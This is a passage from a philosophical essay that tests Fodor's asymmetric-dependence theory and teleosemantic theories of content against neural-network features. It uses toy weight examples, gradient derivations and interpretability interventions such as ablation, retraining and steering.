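Fodor also required the dependence to hold at a given time, rather than across the history of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but salivation doesn't mean food. Cohen describes someone who learned the symbol for aardvarks entirely from pictures, so that aardvarks came to cause the symbol only because pictures had. Fodor's answer is that once the person has learned the symbol, the present dependence runs the other way, and pictures cause the symbol only because aardvarks would.

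This requirement matters for networks because training is part of a network's history. Even if P and Q coincided in every training example, the trained weights determine how the unit responds to P alone, and we can test that response directly. With weights (0.9, 0.1), P alone activates the unit and Q alone doesn't, so there is no law that Qs activate it, and "Q" isn't a candidate for its content. Coextension in training therefore doesn't defeat the theory by itself.

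(Strictly, a unit that only Ps have ever activated gets no content from the theory, because of the requirement that other things activate it too. Without that requirement, any effect with a single lawful cause would mean its cause. But it is odd that a detector has to go wrong, or at least respond to something else, before it means anything.)

With weights (0.6, 0.6), either P or Q can activate the unit on its own, and still does if we set the other's weight to zero. Neither law depends on the other, so the unit's content is at best "P or Q", not "P" or "Q" alone. On this theory, an interpreter who labels the unit "P" and counts its responses to Qs as errors is mistaken, although no one could discover this mistake by testing what activates the intact unit.

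Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for content, so a feature that fails them may still have content for some other reason.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar choice for whole networks. A network that follows an algorithm on all but two inputs strictly implements a slightly different algorithm without error, but it is also natural to say that it implements the original algorithm and misrepresents those two inputs. Fodor's conditions, if they work, give a reason to prefer one description.

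### Near causes

A dog can activate a feature only through pixels or tokens, so the distality problem arises here too. Most of Roche and Sober's probabilistic theories failed to solve this problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it for neural activations. Asymmetric dependence seems to favour the near cause, the pixels or tokens, over the dog.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified case in which dogs cause a state only through one visual pattern. If the pattern stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the state while the pattern went on causing it. The law connecting dogs to the state therefore depends asymmetrically on the law connecting the pattern to the state, so the state means the pattern.

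Fodor replied that no single pattern plays this role. Boghossian quotes a passage in which Fodor points out that almost any glimpse or sound can make someone think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs. The list of patterns is open-ended, and Fodor denied that a simple symbol could refer to an open-ended disjunction. Boghossian has doubts about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument.

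This argument is less convincing for an image classifier, which has fixed weights and no changing background beliefs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, can take $256^{150{,}528}$ forms, or about $10^{362{,}500}$. This number is finite, and the weights leading up to a feature determine exactly which of those images activate it. A language model is closer to what Fodor had in mind, because earlier text can set up a code in which "lamp" stands for dogs, but the number of texts that fit within the model's maximum length is also finite.

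Fodor could say instead that such a set of images isn't a property that can appear in a law, since its members may have nothing in common except that they activate the feature. That seems to be a better defence, but he then needs a way to tell real properties from arbitrary sets without relying on what the feature means.

Often a feature depends on one cue, so we don't need a huge set. Suppose a feature fires on text about the capital of France and on text about Paris, Texas, in both cases because of the token "Paris". Let $c$ be 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and let the feature fire when $0.9c \ge 0.5$. If we set the weight of 0.9 to zero, neither topic activates the feature. If we write about the French capital without naming it, the feature doesn't fire on that text, but the token still activates it elsewhere. The laws linking the two topics to the feature therefore depend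 asymmetrically on the law linking the token to it, so on Fodor's account the feature's content is the token.

If P and Q coincide in training and affect a feature only through a shared cue, Fodor's theory assigns the cue as the feature's content, rather than P or Q. The theory therefore tends to assign contents that are patterns of pixels or tokens. This may be right for a feature in an early layer, since little besides the token has reached it, but the same argument applies to a late feature whenever one cue carries all the influence.

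Several independent cues lead to a different result. Suppose that text about dogs activates a feature through the words "dog", "puppy" and "barked", and that the feature fires when

$$0.6c_1 + 0.6c_2 + 0.6c_3 \ge 0.5.$$

If we remove any one weight, text about dogs still activates the feature through the other two words, so the dog law doesn't depend on any single word. The laws linking each word to the feature don't depend on the dog law either, since "The sergeant barked an order" activates the feature whether or not text about dogs generally does. Because none of these laws is basic, Fodor's conditions give the feature no content.

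An interpreter could combine the cues into one property, "contains 'dog', 'puppy' or 'barked'". The law linking that property to the feature does look basic, because removing all three weights also removes the effect of text about dogs. The disjunction has only three members, so Fodor's objection to open-ended disjunctions doesn't rule it out. The feature therefore has either no content or a list of words as its content, and neither result supports the label "dog".

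### Kinds that no input separates

People once had no way to tell jadeite from nephrite and called both jade. Whatever stopped jadeite from causing thoughts of jade would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on Fodor's conditions the symbol "jade" can mean neither mineral, because the dependence between them is symmetric. It argues that the symbol can't mean jade either, since breaking the link with either mineral would break the link with jade.

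This situation arises in a network whenever two properties produce the same input. If software converts images to greyscale before a classifier receives them, a red ball and a green ball of equal brightness can produce identical inputs. No change to the classifier's weights could then break the link between one ball and a feature while preserving the link for the other. Few people would object to a theory that left the feature's content indeterminate between "red ball" and "green ball" in this case.

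Boghossian's example is harder to accept. He imagines a substance, ABC, which is not water but which people could distinguish from water only in gravity too strong to survive. He thinks that our word "water" would still not refer to ABC. Fodor responded by requiring that a symbol's content must actually have caused the symbol. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has caused nobody to think "water", so this requirement excludes it.

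Boghossian answers that we can suppose our own lakes contain traces of ABC. ABC then sometimes causes "water" thoughts, so Fodor's theory has to include it in the content of "water", although it seems to be an impurity. The requirement of actual causation also prevents a simple symbol from meaning "unicorn" if no unicorn has ever caused anything. For a network, the requirement gives the training data a small role in fixing content, since a property can have activated the feature during training. But it doesn't help us choose between two properties that occurred in the same training examples if both are linked to the feature.

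Some properties coincide by a law of nature. Cohen supposes that all and only aardvarks are nocturnal, termite-eating, burrowing African mammals. Fodor can say that things that fit this description cause the aardvark symbol only because aardvarks do. In a network, we may be able to check such a claim without changing any law of nature. If the two properties affect the feature through different parts of the input, we can block one route and see what happens to the other.

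This fails when two properties necessarily coincide, as being triangular and being trilateral do. Cutting a route can separate a network's cues but not the properties themselves. As Cohen argues, no possible world has one property without the other, so neither law can hold while the other fails. Fodor recognised the problem in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) and proposed to solve it by looking at the inferences a symbol takes part in. Critics dispute whether that works, and even if it does, the relation between the symbol and its causes no longer fixes the content alone.

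### Electrodes and steering

A well-placed electrode could produce almost any brain state, and it would still do so if dogs no longer produced that state. If the electrode's effect doesn't depend on the effect of dogs, the state doesn't meet Fodor's conditions for meaning "dog". The same is true of nearly every brain state, so hardly any would meet his conditions for meaning anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Adams and Aizawa.

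Activation steering is the equivalent in a network. A researcher adds $k$ times the feature's direction $v$ to the activations $a$, which changes the feature's activity to

$$v \cdot (a + kv) = v \cdot a + k\lVert v \rVert^2.$$

The term that steering adds doesn't depend on the input or on any earlier weight. Steering would still raise the activity of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature if we deleted every connection by which text about the bridge affects it.

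Fodor's dependence condition covers only things that actually activate the feature, so a feature that nobody has steered could pass. But then the first researcher to steer it would take away its content, which is hard to believe. It seems better to count only causes that act through the network's input. This restriction can be stated without mentioning content, so it respects Fodor's rule against circularity, and a network's input is easy to identify. It still allows some artificial causes, such as an image found by optimisation that looks like noise to people but activates a dog feature. Whether the noise activates the feature only because dogs do would depend on the routes that both take through the network.

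Researchers normally steer a feature to see how the output changes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, links this practice to theories on which a state's content depends partly on how the state is used. Asymmetric dependence concerns only a state's causes. Amplifying the bridge feature made a model keep mentioning the bridge, but this effect doesn't support the feature's label on Fodor's theory, even if it does on others.

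### Where to break a law

In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins points out that mice cause the mouse symbol by looking mousey, and that shrews cause it too because they also look mousey. Fodor needs it to be true that shrews would stop causing the symbol if mice did, and that mice would still cause it if shrews stopped. Cummins argues that both conditionals are true only if we suppose that a different law is broken in each.

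We can break the mouse law by stopping the mousey look from causing the symbol. Shrews then stop causing it too, as Fodor wants. But we can also break the law by changing how mice look, perhaps with a disfiguring disease. Shrews still look mousey, so they still cause the symbol. To break the shrew law, Fodor needs us to change how shrews look and leave the link from look to symbol alone, because breaking that link would affect mice as well.

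One could stipulate that we break the shared link when testing the proposed content and the unshared link when testing its rivals. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against this, but he doubts that such a complicated condition explains why the symbol means "mouse". A more serious problem is that the same rule also implies that the symbol means "shrew". If we propose "shrew" as the content, breaking the shared link removes the effect of both shrews and mice, while changing how mice look removes only the effect of mice.

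We need a reason to favour mice that doesn't come from the rule. If a person who learned to tell the animals apart went on using the symbol for mice, that would presumably be because the symbol already means "mouse", so their usage can't explain why it has that meaning. Several critics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make this objection in a general form. They ask why foxes should cause a brain event only because dogs do, and suspect that any good answer will mention what the event means.

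Putnam makes a similar objection using people who pretend to be soldiers, who also cause others to use the word "soldier". If they didn't, he suggests, the most likely explanation would be that the word meant something else. Real soldiers wouldn't cause its use then either, so the dependence would be symmetric. To avoid this, Fodor could appeal to a situation in which everyone can always spot a pretender. Putnam thinks that situation is much further from reality than one in which the word means something else, and that describing it already assumes a language with meanings.

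We can partly answer these critics in the case of a network. If foxes at dusk activate a feature only through components that dogs also use, we can explain the dependence by the wiring, without mentioning meaning. But the wiring doesn't determine which connection we should break to test the dependence. Greenberg argues in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* that the supposedly basic law generally relies on some mechanism that the other laws don't share. Suppose dogs affect a feature through a component $d$ and foxes through a component $e$, and both feed a third component $h$. If we delete the connection from $d$ to $h$, dogs lose their effect and foxes keep theirs, so the fox law doesn't depend on the dog law.

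Another objection, from Ned Block, is that the letters "cow" could have meant "tree", in which case trees would cause people to produce those letters and cows wouldn't. Fodor replies, in a passage Mariano quotes, that we have to break the cow law while keeping everything else equal. Block's world also adds a link between trees and the word. A world that only lacks the link with cows is closer to ours, and in that world nothing else causes the word.

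*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) makes a related argument that there is no good reason to think individual units in a network have specifiable contents, because changes to the weights can alter what a unit contributes. Fodor could reply that what a unit would do after arbitrary rewiring is irrelevant to its present content, and that only the smallest changes count. But this reply requires a way to measure the size of a change.

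### Deleting, editing and retraining

What Fodor treats as another possible world can be, for an engineer, a copy of the network with edited weights. The theory then becomes easier to test, but the answer can depend on the edit. Take a unit that fires when

$$0.6p + 0.8q \ge 0.5.$$

Either P or Q alone activates the unit. We can break a property's link to the unit by setting the property's weight to zero, or by raising the threshold until the property alone no longer activates the unit. We can also retrain the unit on examples in which the property occurs alone and the unit should not activate.

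Suppose that retraining adjusts the threshold as fast as the weights, and that we use it to break Q's link. Each step lowers Q's weight and raises the threshold by the same amount. P's weight doesn't change, since P is absent from these examples. Once Q's weight and the threshold have each moved by slightly more than 0.15, the weight is just under 0.65 and the threshold is just over it. Q alone no longer activates the unit, and neither does P alone, because it contributes only 0.6.

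| Way of breaking a link | Does Q still activate the unit after P's link breaks? | Does P still activate it after Q's link breaks? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the property's weight to zero | Yes | Yes | At best "P or Q" |
| Raise the threshold | Yes | No | "Q" |
| Retrain the weight and threshold | Yes | No | "Q" |

If we test the original unit by deleting links, it means "P or Q", so Ps activate it correctly, but if we test the same unit by raising the threshold or retraining, it means "Q", so Ps activate it by mistake. The result also depends on the retraining data. If we had also trained the unit to keep firing on examples of P alone, retraining could have preserved P's link, and the result would have matched deletion.

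Comparing the smallest edits to the network might settle what the unit means. Fodor sometimes stated his theory in terms of nearby worlds, in passages that Boghossian and Mariano quote. On this version, a symbol means "cow" if some world in which only cows cause it is closer to ours than any world in which other things cause it and cows don't. Let distance be the total change in the two weights, with the threshold fixed. We can make Q the only cause by lowering P's weight by slightly more than 0.1, but making P the only cause requires lowering Q's weight by slightly more than 0.3. The world in which Q is the only cause is therefore closer, so the unit means "Q".

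Cohen's pair of conditionals gives a different result for the same edits. When we lower Q's weight just enough to break its link, P still activates the unit, so P's law doesn't depend on Q's. The nearby-worlds version identifies the stronger link, but one link can be stronger without the other depending on it.

Distance also depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights we use to describe the network. For a unit that replaces negative sums with zero, we can double its incoming weights and threshold and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. But edits that were small relative to others may then be large relative to them.

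### A procedure for testing a feature

Nobody appears to have tested asymmetric dependence on a trained network, though such a study may exist, so what follows is a proposal. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) comes closest, but it uses Fodor's theory of concepts, not his theory of what fixes their content. It found that networks' behaviour was consistent with many of that theory's predictions, but it did not find a causal connection between the representations of simple concepts and those of the complex concepts built from them.

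A researcher would first choose a feature and a set of rival contents, including P, Q, and any cue through which both could activate the feature. The researcher would then collect or construct inputs that contain P alone, Q alone, both, neither, and the cue without P or Q. If only one rival activates the feature, there may be no dependence between connections to test. If several do, the researcher has to trace how each one activates the feature through the network.

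In a transformer, the residual stream makes part of this easy. If we leave out rescaling, the activity of a feature with direction $v$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$v \cdot h_\ell = v \cdot h_0 + \sum_j v \cdot o_j,$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $o_j$ is what each earlier attention or MLP part adds. A term that is large on inputs with P alone and small on inputs with neither property probably carries some of P's influence. The researcher can break that route by replacing the term with its average value on inputs with neither property.

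Several routes may run through the same part of the network, in which case switching off the whole part would break more than the route being tested. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that one often has to translate the activations into other coordinates before intervening, and that an intervention may replace a whole function instead of changing a few activations. The result then also rests on an assumption about which coordinates to use.

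The researcher should break each link in more than one way, for instance by removing a route in one copy of the network and retraining another copy. After each change, the researcher should check that no new kind of input activates the feature. If one does, the change has added a law as well as breaking one, and Fodor's "all else equal" clause rules it out. The network should also still do well on unrelated inputs, since general damage could make links look dependent when they aren't.

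A simple measure of dependence is the share of a feature's activity that remains after a link is broken. For inputs with Q alone, let $R(Q \mid \text{no } P)$ be the feature's average activity after P's link is broken, divided by its average activity before. Define $R(P \mid \text{no } Q)$ the same way, with P and Q swapped. If the content is P, $R(Q \mid \text{no } P)$ should be close to 0 and $R(P \mid \text{no } Q)$ should be close to 1. If both are close to 1, the links are independent and "P or Q" is the best candidate. If both are close to 0, the properties probably share a cue, and the researcher should test that cue as a possible content.

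Real features will often give intermediate values, such as 0.4 and 0.8. Fodor's conditions don't cover those, because on his theory one law either depends on another or it doesn't. There is a more basic problem if removing a route gives a clearly different ratio from retraining, as it would for the unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Anyone defending a label would then have to explain, without assuming what the feature means, why one way of breaking the link is the right one.

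## Content from function, and what training selects for

A column of mercury in a glass tube can be used to measure temperature or pressure, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its function determines which one it measures. Teleosemantic theories apply this idea to minds. They hold that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating or of guiding action towards.

An instrument's function comes from its makers' intentions. A theory of meaning can't presuppose intentions, so most teleosemantic theories start from a history of selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is the heart's function because it kept earlier animals alive and so helps explain why animals have hearts today, which the noise doesn't. A heart that has stopped still has this function, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it.

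Representation can fail in the same way. In the encyclopedia's example, some rabbits inherit neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, so the neurons spread through the population and acquire the function of indicating dogs. When a stuffed dog sets them off, they misrepresent it as a real dog.

The neurons could even be wrong most of the time. Suppose that failing to notice a dog costs a rabbit $m$ and freezing for nothing costs it $c$. Freezing pays whenever

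$$\Pr(\text{dog}) > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If $m$ is 99 times $c$, the rabbit does best to freeze whenever the chance that it faces a dog is greater than one in a hundred. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) similarly say in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that prey animals may often represent a predator as present when there is none, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

Teleosemantic theories differ over where to look for the function. In 1981, Dretske appealed to a period of learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he proposed that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. For example, training might strengthen the connection from a feature to the output "dog" because the feature indicates dogs. Ruth Millikan begins with the consumer, the part of the system that uses the state.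 She takes the content to be the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why the consumer survived. Karen Neander begins with the part that produces the state and asks what selection shaped that part to respond to.

Nicholas Shea (2018) allows more kinds of history to establish a function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the three processes he accepts: natural selection, a contribution to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. Training a network is clearly a case of learning from feedback.

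Training may suit these theories better than evolution does. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape anything as fine-grained as the firing of particular neurons, since brains are plastic and vary a lot between individuals. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight individually. But these theories require more than a history of selection. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains, a state must also be used downstream in the right way before selection can give it content.

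### The fox on the last day

In Dretske's 1981 version, a teacher trains a learner to respond to dogs but not to foxes, stuffed dogs or questions about dogs. Training ends once the learner's internal state has acquired the function of responding to dogs, and any later response to a fox is an error.

Fodor objected in 1984 that if the learner had seen a fox just before training ended, the fox would have set off the state too. We could then equally well say that the state means "dog or fox". The obvious answer, that the teacher meant the learner to learn "dog", relies on the teacher's intentions. Fodor also doubted that learning stops at any clear point.

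For a network, we can test whether the fox would have activated the feature. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a researcher can load the last copy saved before training ended, run a picture of a fox through it and measure the feature's activity. If the feature is active, Fodor's claim is true of that network.

Dretske could reply that what training would have done about the fox also matters. Suppose the network gives the fox a probability of 0.8 of being a dog. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient at the input to the output unit is the prediction minus the target. If an annotator had labelled the picture "not a dog", the gradient would be $0.8 - 0 = 0.8$, and training would have weakened the response. With the label "dog", it would be $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, and training would have strengthened the response. One picture changes very little,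 so a proper test would retrain an earlier copy of the network on a few hundred foxes labelled "not a dog". If the response disappeared, we could fairly say that the training procedure would have corrected it if the original data had included such examples.

This reply still depends on labels, because a loss function gives a penalty for any labelled picture but doesn't supply the label. To know what an annotator would have written under the fox, we have to know what the annotators were looking for, which raises Fodor's complaint again. The complaint is serious if the theory has to explain the annotators' own thoughts, but much less serious if we only want to label features and accept that their content derives from what people meant, as a thermometer's does.

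It is also not always clear when learning ends. Developers stop changing the weights on a definite day, but they often resume later to fine-tune the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière count a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt as a kind of learning, although the weights stay the same.

### Frogs, flies and small dark things

Fodor's best-known objection to teleosemantics concerns a frog that snaps at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving things, such as pellets that an experimenter throws past it. The state that triggers the snap might mean "fly", in which case the frog is mistaken about the pellet, or it might mean "small dark moving thing", in which case it isn't. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour one answer over the other. If all the small dark moving things in the frog's pond are flies, a frog that snaps at flies eats exactly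 as much as a frog that snaps at small dark moving things.

A little algebra makes it clear how much of this is right. Let $D$ mean that something is small, dark and moving, and let $N$ mean that it's nourishing. Eating something nourishing gains the frog $b$, and a wasted snap costs it $c$. A frog that snaps whenever $D$ holds gains, on average for each thing that passes,

$$b\,\Pr(D \text{ and } N) - c\,\Pr(D \text{ and not } N).$$

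A rival frog that detected nourishment directly, perhaps by smell, would gain $b\,\Pr(N)$. When $D$ and $N$ always coincide, the second term above is zero and both frogs gain $b\,\Pr(N)$. Selection then favors neither detector, so which one spreads depends on which mutation happened to occur.

The standard reply uses a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He described a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes. Only the smallest balls get through, and all of them are green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through. A small ball painted red would still fall through. So there can be selection for one coextensive property and not another if only one of them affects what gets selected.

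We can apply the same check to the frog by changing the flies. If we replace them with pellets that look the same, the frogs snap at the pellets and starve. If we make the flies large and pale, the frogs ignore good food. So the snap depends on how the fly looks, and the benefit depends on what the fly is made of. Sober's distinction rules out properties that have no effect, such as the flies all having hatched on the north bank. But the fly's appearance and its nourishment both helped the frog's ancestors survive, at different stages of the same process, so "selected for" applies to both.

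In the encyclopedia's version with rabbits, the rival contents are "dog" and "dog look-alike". Millikan and Neander replied that the neurons helped rabbits by letting them avoid dogs, since look-alikes don't eat rabbits. Agar responded that the same reasoning would make the content something like "predator of such-and-such a kind" rather than "dog". Function-based theories can also assign very different contents to the same state, as they do with the frog. For Millikan, the frog's state means roughly "frog food", so the frog is wrong about the pellet. Neander thinks it means something small, dark and moving, which is true of the pellet.

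### Two weights that always move together

Gradient descent has its own version of the two equally well-fed frogs. As we saw, the weights of the two-input unit, which fires when $z = w_p\,p + w_q\,q$ is at least 0.5, change by equal amounts if P and Q coincide in training. The derivation shows which assumptions this needs. Each training example has a target $y$, which is 1 when both properties are present and 0 when neither is. A loss $L(z, y)$ measures how far the unit is from the target. By the chain rule,

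$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_q} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,q.$$

Since $p = q$ on every example, these two gradients are equal. Gradient descent subtracts the average gradient, times a step size $\eta$, from each weight. The difference between the weights therefore changes by

$$\Delta(w_p - w_q) = -\eta \left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,(p - q) \right\rangle = 0,$$

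where the angle brackets mean an average over the training examples. However long training lasts, $w_p - w_q$ keeps its starting value.

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-y)^2$, half the examples have both properties, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the weights start at (0.45, −0.35). On an example with both properties, $z$ is 0.1 and the target is 1, so the error is −0.9. This averages to −0.45 over all the examples, so the first step raises each weight by 0.045. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, until the weights sum to 1 and each has risen by 0.45. They end at (0.9, 0.1), and the unit detects P. If the weights start at (−0.35, 0.45) instead, both again rise by 0.45, so they end at (0.1, 0.9) and the unit detects Q.

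The result requires the two properties to coincide on every example. If we add examples of P alone with target 1 and of Q alone with target 0, training drives the weights to (1, 0) from any start. Both weights also need the same step size. Momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, preserve the result because they compute each weight's step from its past gradients, which are identical for the two weights here.

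The inputs must also be equally large. Suppose the network records Q's presence as 2 instead of 1. The gradient on $w_q$ is then twice as large, and each unit of $w_q$ adds twice as much to the sum. From a start of (0, 0), the weights end at (0.2, 0.4), so P contributes 0.2 to the sum and Q contributes 0.8. Training now produces a Q-detector, although the targets favour neither property.

Weight decay, which many developers use to keep weights small, changes the result in another way. It shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, so after $t$ steps

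$$w_p - w_q = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\,(w_p - w_q)_{\text{start}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the starting difference of 0.8 falls to about 0.29 after 1,000 steps and to about 0.005 after 5,000. The sum of the weights settles near 0.99, slightly below 1. Both weights therefore end just under 0.5, and neither property can fire the unit alone.

The choice of loss matters too. The logistic loss, which is common in classification, always falls as the sum of the weights grows, so training keeps raising both weights. If we start at (0.45, −0.35) and stop when the sum reaches 2, the weights are (1.4, 0.6), and either property alone fires the unit.

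| Start | Loss | End | The unit detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, −0.35) | Squared error | (0.9, 0.1) | P |
| (−0.35, 0.45) | Squared error | (0.1, 0.9) | Q |
| (0.45, −0.35) | Squared error, with weight decay for 5,000 steps | (0.498, 0.492) | P and Q |
| (0.45, −0.35) | Logistic, stopped at a sum of 2 | (1.4, 0.6) | P or Q |

All four units come from the same examples with the same targets.

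### What is left of "selected for P"

Training raised the first unit's responses to P and to Q in the table by exactly the same amount, and the whole difference between them was there at the start. Training therefore selected a P-detector in that run, but it did not select the unit for detecting P rather than Q.

A defender of function can appeal to two facts, the first of which is how the unit works. The unit with weights (0.9, 0.1) gets its training examples right because it responds to P, and it would not activate if we removed P from one of them. So its response to P explains why training kept it as it was, even though a response to Q would have done equally well. This reasoning gives the first unit the content P and the second the content Q. But it gives the unit with weights (1.4, 0.6) the content "P or Q", under which the unit makes no errors, so the reasoning adds little to the idea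 that a feature means whatever its activity causally depends on.

The other fact is where the targets came from. Let P be the presence of a dog and Q the presence of a lead, and suppose the annotators looked for dogs. Then dogs rather than leads caused the targets, much as nourishment rather than appearance fed the frog. On this reading, all four units have the function of indicating dogs. The unit with weights (1.4, 0.6) therefore misrepresents an input that contains only a lead, which tracking alone could not establish.

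The second reading also assigns the content "dog" to the unit with weights (0.1, 0.9), which fires at leads without dogs but not at dogs without leads. An interpreter who labels that unit "dog" has described what it was for, but will predict its behaviour very badly on inputs unlike the training data. We can't choose between the readings by appealing to function, because both the response and the source of the targets are part of the history that explains the unit.

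### Function as a guide for interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, introduces teleosemantics to interpretability researchers. Suppose someone gives a blurry photograph of a cow at night to a network that cleans up images. The network's horse vector becomes active, and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher who expects a horse vector to be active exactly when a horse is present will conclude that this one is polysemantic, when the network has actually made a mistake. Wentworth concludes that researchers need to know what training optimised a vector for, as well as what the vector does. He isn't sure that selection history is the right account of function, but he says it does at least address error.

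The most damaging of the objections that readers of the dialogue raised to this proposal is that training penalises only errors in the network's output. A network can therefore recognise objects perfectly even if its components respond to odd mixtures of things, as long as the components combine correctly. Suppose one component $f_1$ is active on horses and on cows at night, another component $f_2$ is active only on cows at night, and the output is $f_1 - f_2$. For a cow at night, the output is correctly zero. With squared error, the gradient reaching $f_1$ is then also zero, so training doesn't stop $f_1$ from responding to the cow. The function of the whole network is to detect horses, but that doesn't make $f_1$ a horse detector that is sometimes wrong. Gradient descent does adjust each weight separately, but the size and direction of each adjustment depend on what the other parts are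 doing.

Another reader objects that firing at cows at night can't be a malfunction if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, because selection then never acted against it. This seems too strong. A heart stopped by a newly invented poison is malfunctioning, even though selection never acted against that poison. The reader's other point is harder to answer. Selection never favoured responding to this particular horse either, and the response to both animals is a side effect of having responded usefully to others. To say that the horse belongs with those earlier animals and the cow doesn't, we need to know which kind selection favoured, and coextension makes that unclear.

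The same reader suggests that the response to the cow is a malfunction if future selection will correct it. This suits networks that developers keep retraining, but it makes a feature's present content depend on what the developers decide later. If they delete the model instead of retraining it, the feature may never have misrepresented anything.

Another objection is that error can be explained without selection. If the horse neurons lead someone to expect a horse when the light comes on, and the light shows a cow, the expectation was wrong whatever the neurons' history. If the person expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the neurons may just mean "horse or cow at night". This proposal places the error in the predictions that follow from the feature rather than in the feature itself, so those predictions need contents of their own.

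### Whether functions can reach beyond text

A language model is first trained to predict the next token of a text. Its features might therefore have functions that concern only text, however well they track the world. The vector grounding problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière call it, is whether such a model's internal states can be about anything other than text. The name comes from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

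"The Vector Grounding Problem" sets two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. According to the paper, language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people similarly know about enriched uranium only from others, since they have never been near it.

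The second condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for training that might add further functions. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. Developers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the model so that this network scores its answers highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of producing true statements and misrepresents when it produces a false one.

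More tentatively, they suggest that prediction may be enough in a closed domain such as a board game. Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of Othello moves, developed an internal representation of the board, perhaps because tracking the board is the most efficient way to predict legal moves. But they deny that CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, has functions that involve the world, even though it takes images as input. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the two conditions and concludes that language models can meet both without images or a body.

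Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is too small a part of training to make the difference between having content and having none. Most of a model's abilities come from pre-training, the earlier stage in which it only predicts text. He also thinks pre-training can't supply the missing function, because a model could presumably learn to do well at continuing texts in a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing.

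Fine-tuning is only a small share of training, but that doesn't seem decisive. On a theory of function, a state's function depends on which of its effects explains why it persisted, however short the episode was. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this in a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, where they say that some internal states persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. A researcher could test this for a particular feature by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the real rankings and another on shuffled ones. If the feature survives equally well in both, its connection with truth doesn't explain why it survived.

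Other critics accept that fine-tuning selects for something but disagree about what it selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that after pre-training, features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the world itself selected the frog, since a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, whereas a language model only has to satisfy raters. The raters are in touch with the world, and the model is connected to it through them.

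For the two-weight unit, let P be "this statement is true" and Q be "the raters believe this statement". If the raters never make a mistake in the training data, P and Q coincide there, and the rankings can't favour one over the other. Now suppose the raters judge 1,000 statements and mistakenly believe 50 of them. A state that tracks their beliefs predicts their approval in all 1,000 cases, and a state that tracks the truth predicts it in 950. Training therefore rewards tracking belief in the 50 cases where the two properties differ. The frog's reward depended on the fly being food, whatever it looked like, but the model's reward depends on how a statement looks to a rater, so the reply that helped with the frog favours Q over P as the content of the model's state.

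This counts against the argument from human feedback, but not against every way that training could connect a model to the world. If a program runs the code that a model writes and rewards the model only when the code works, the model's success doesn't depend on what a rater believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post gives the example of models that control robots, where some internal states may persist because they help the model choose actions that succeed.

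Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers' use of words such as "outside" and "heavy" changes with their surroundings, while the model keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air. This example is less persuasive, because a frog that inherited its detector from ancestors in a pond would also keep snapping in a room full of pellets. Both the frog and the model have states that suit the conditions that shaped them, and on a theory of function, this is why we can call their responses mistakes.

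For the simplest language networks, the case for contents that concern text is strong. Word2vec is an algorithm that trains a small network to predict missing words and then uses some of its weights as a vector, or embedding, for each word. Grindrod cites a proof that one version of it implicitly breaks down a table of how strongly words are associated with their contexts. For a word $w$ and a context $c$, each entry of the table is, up to a constant,

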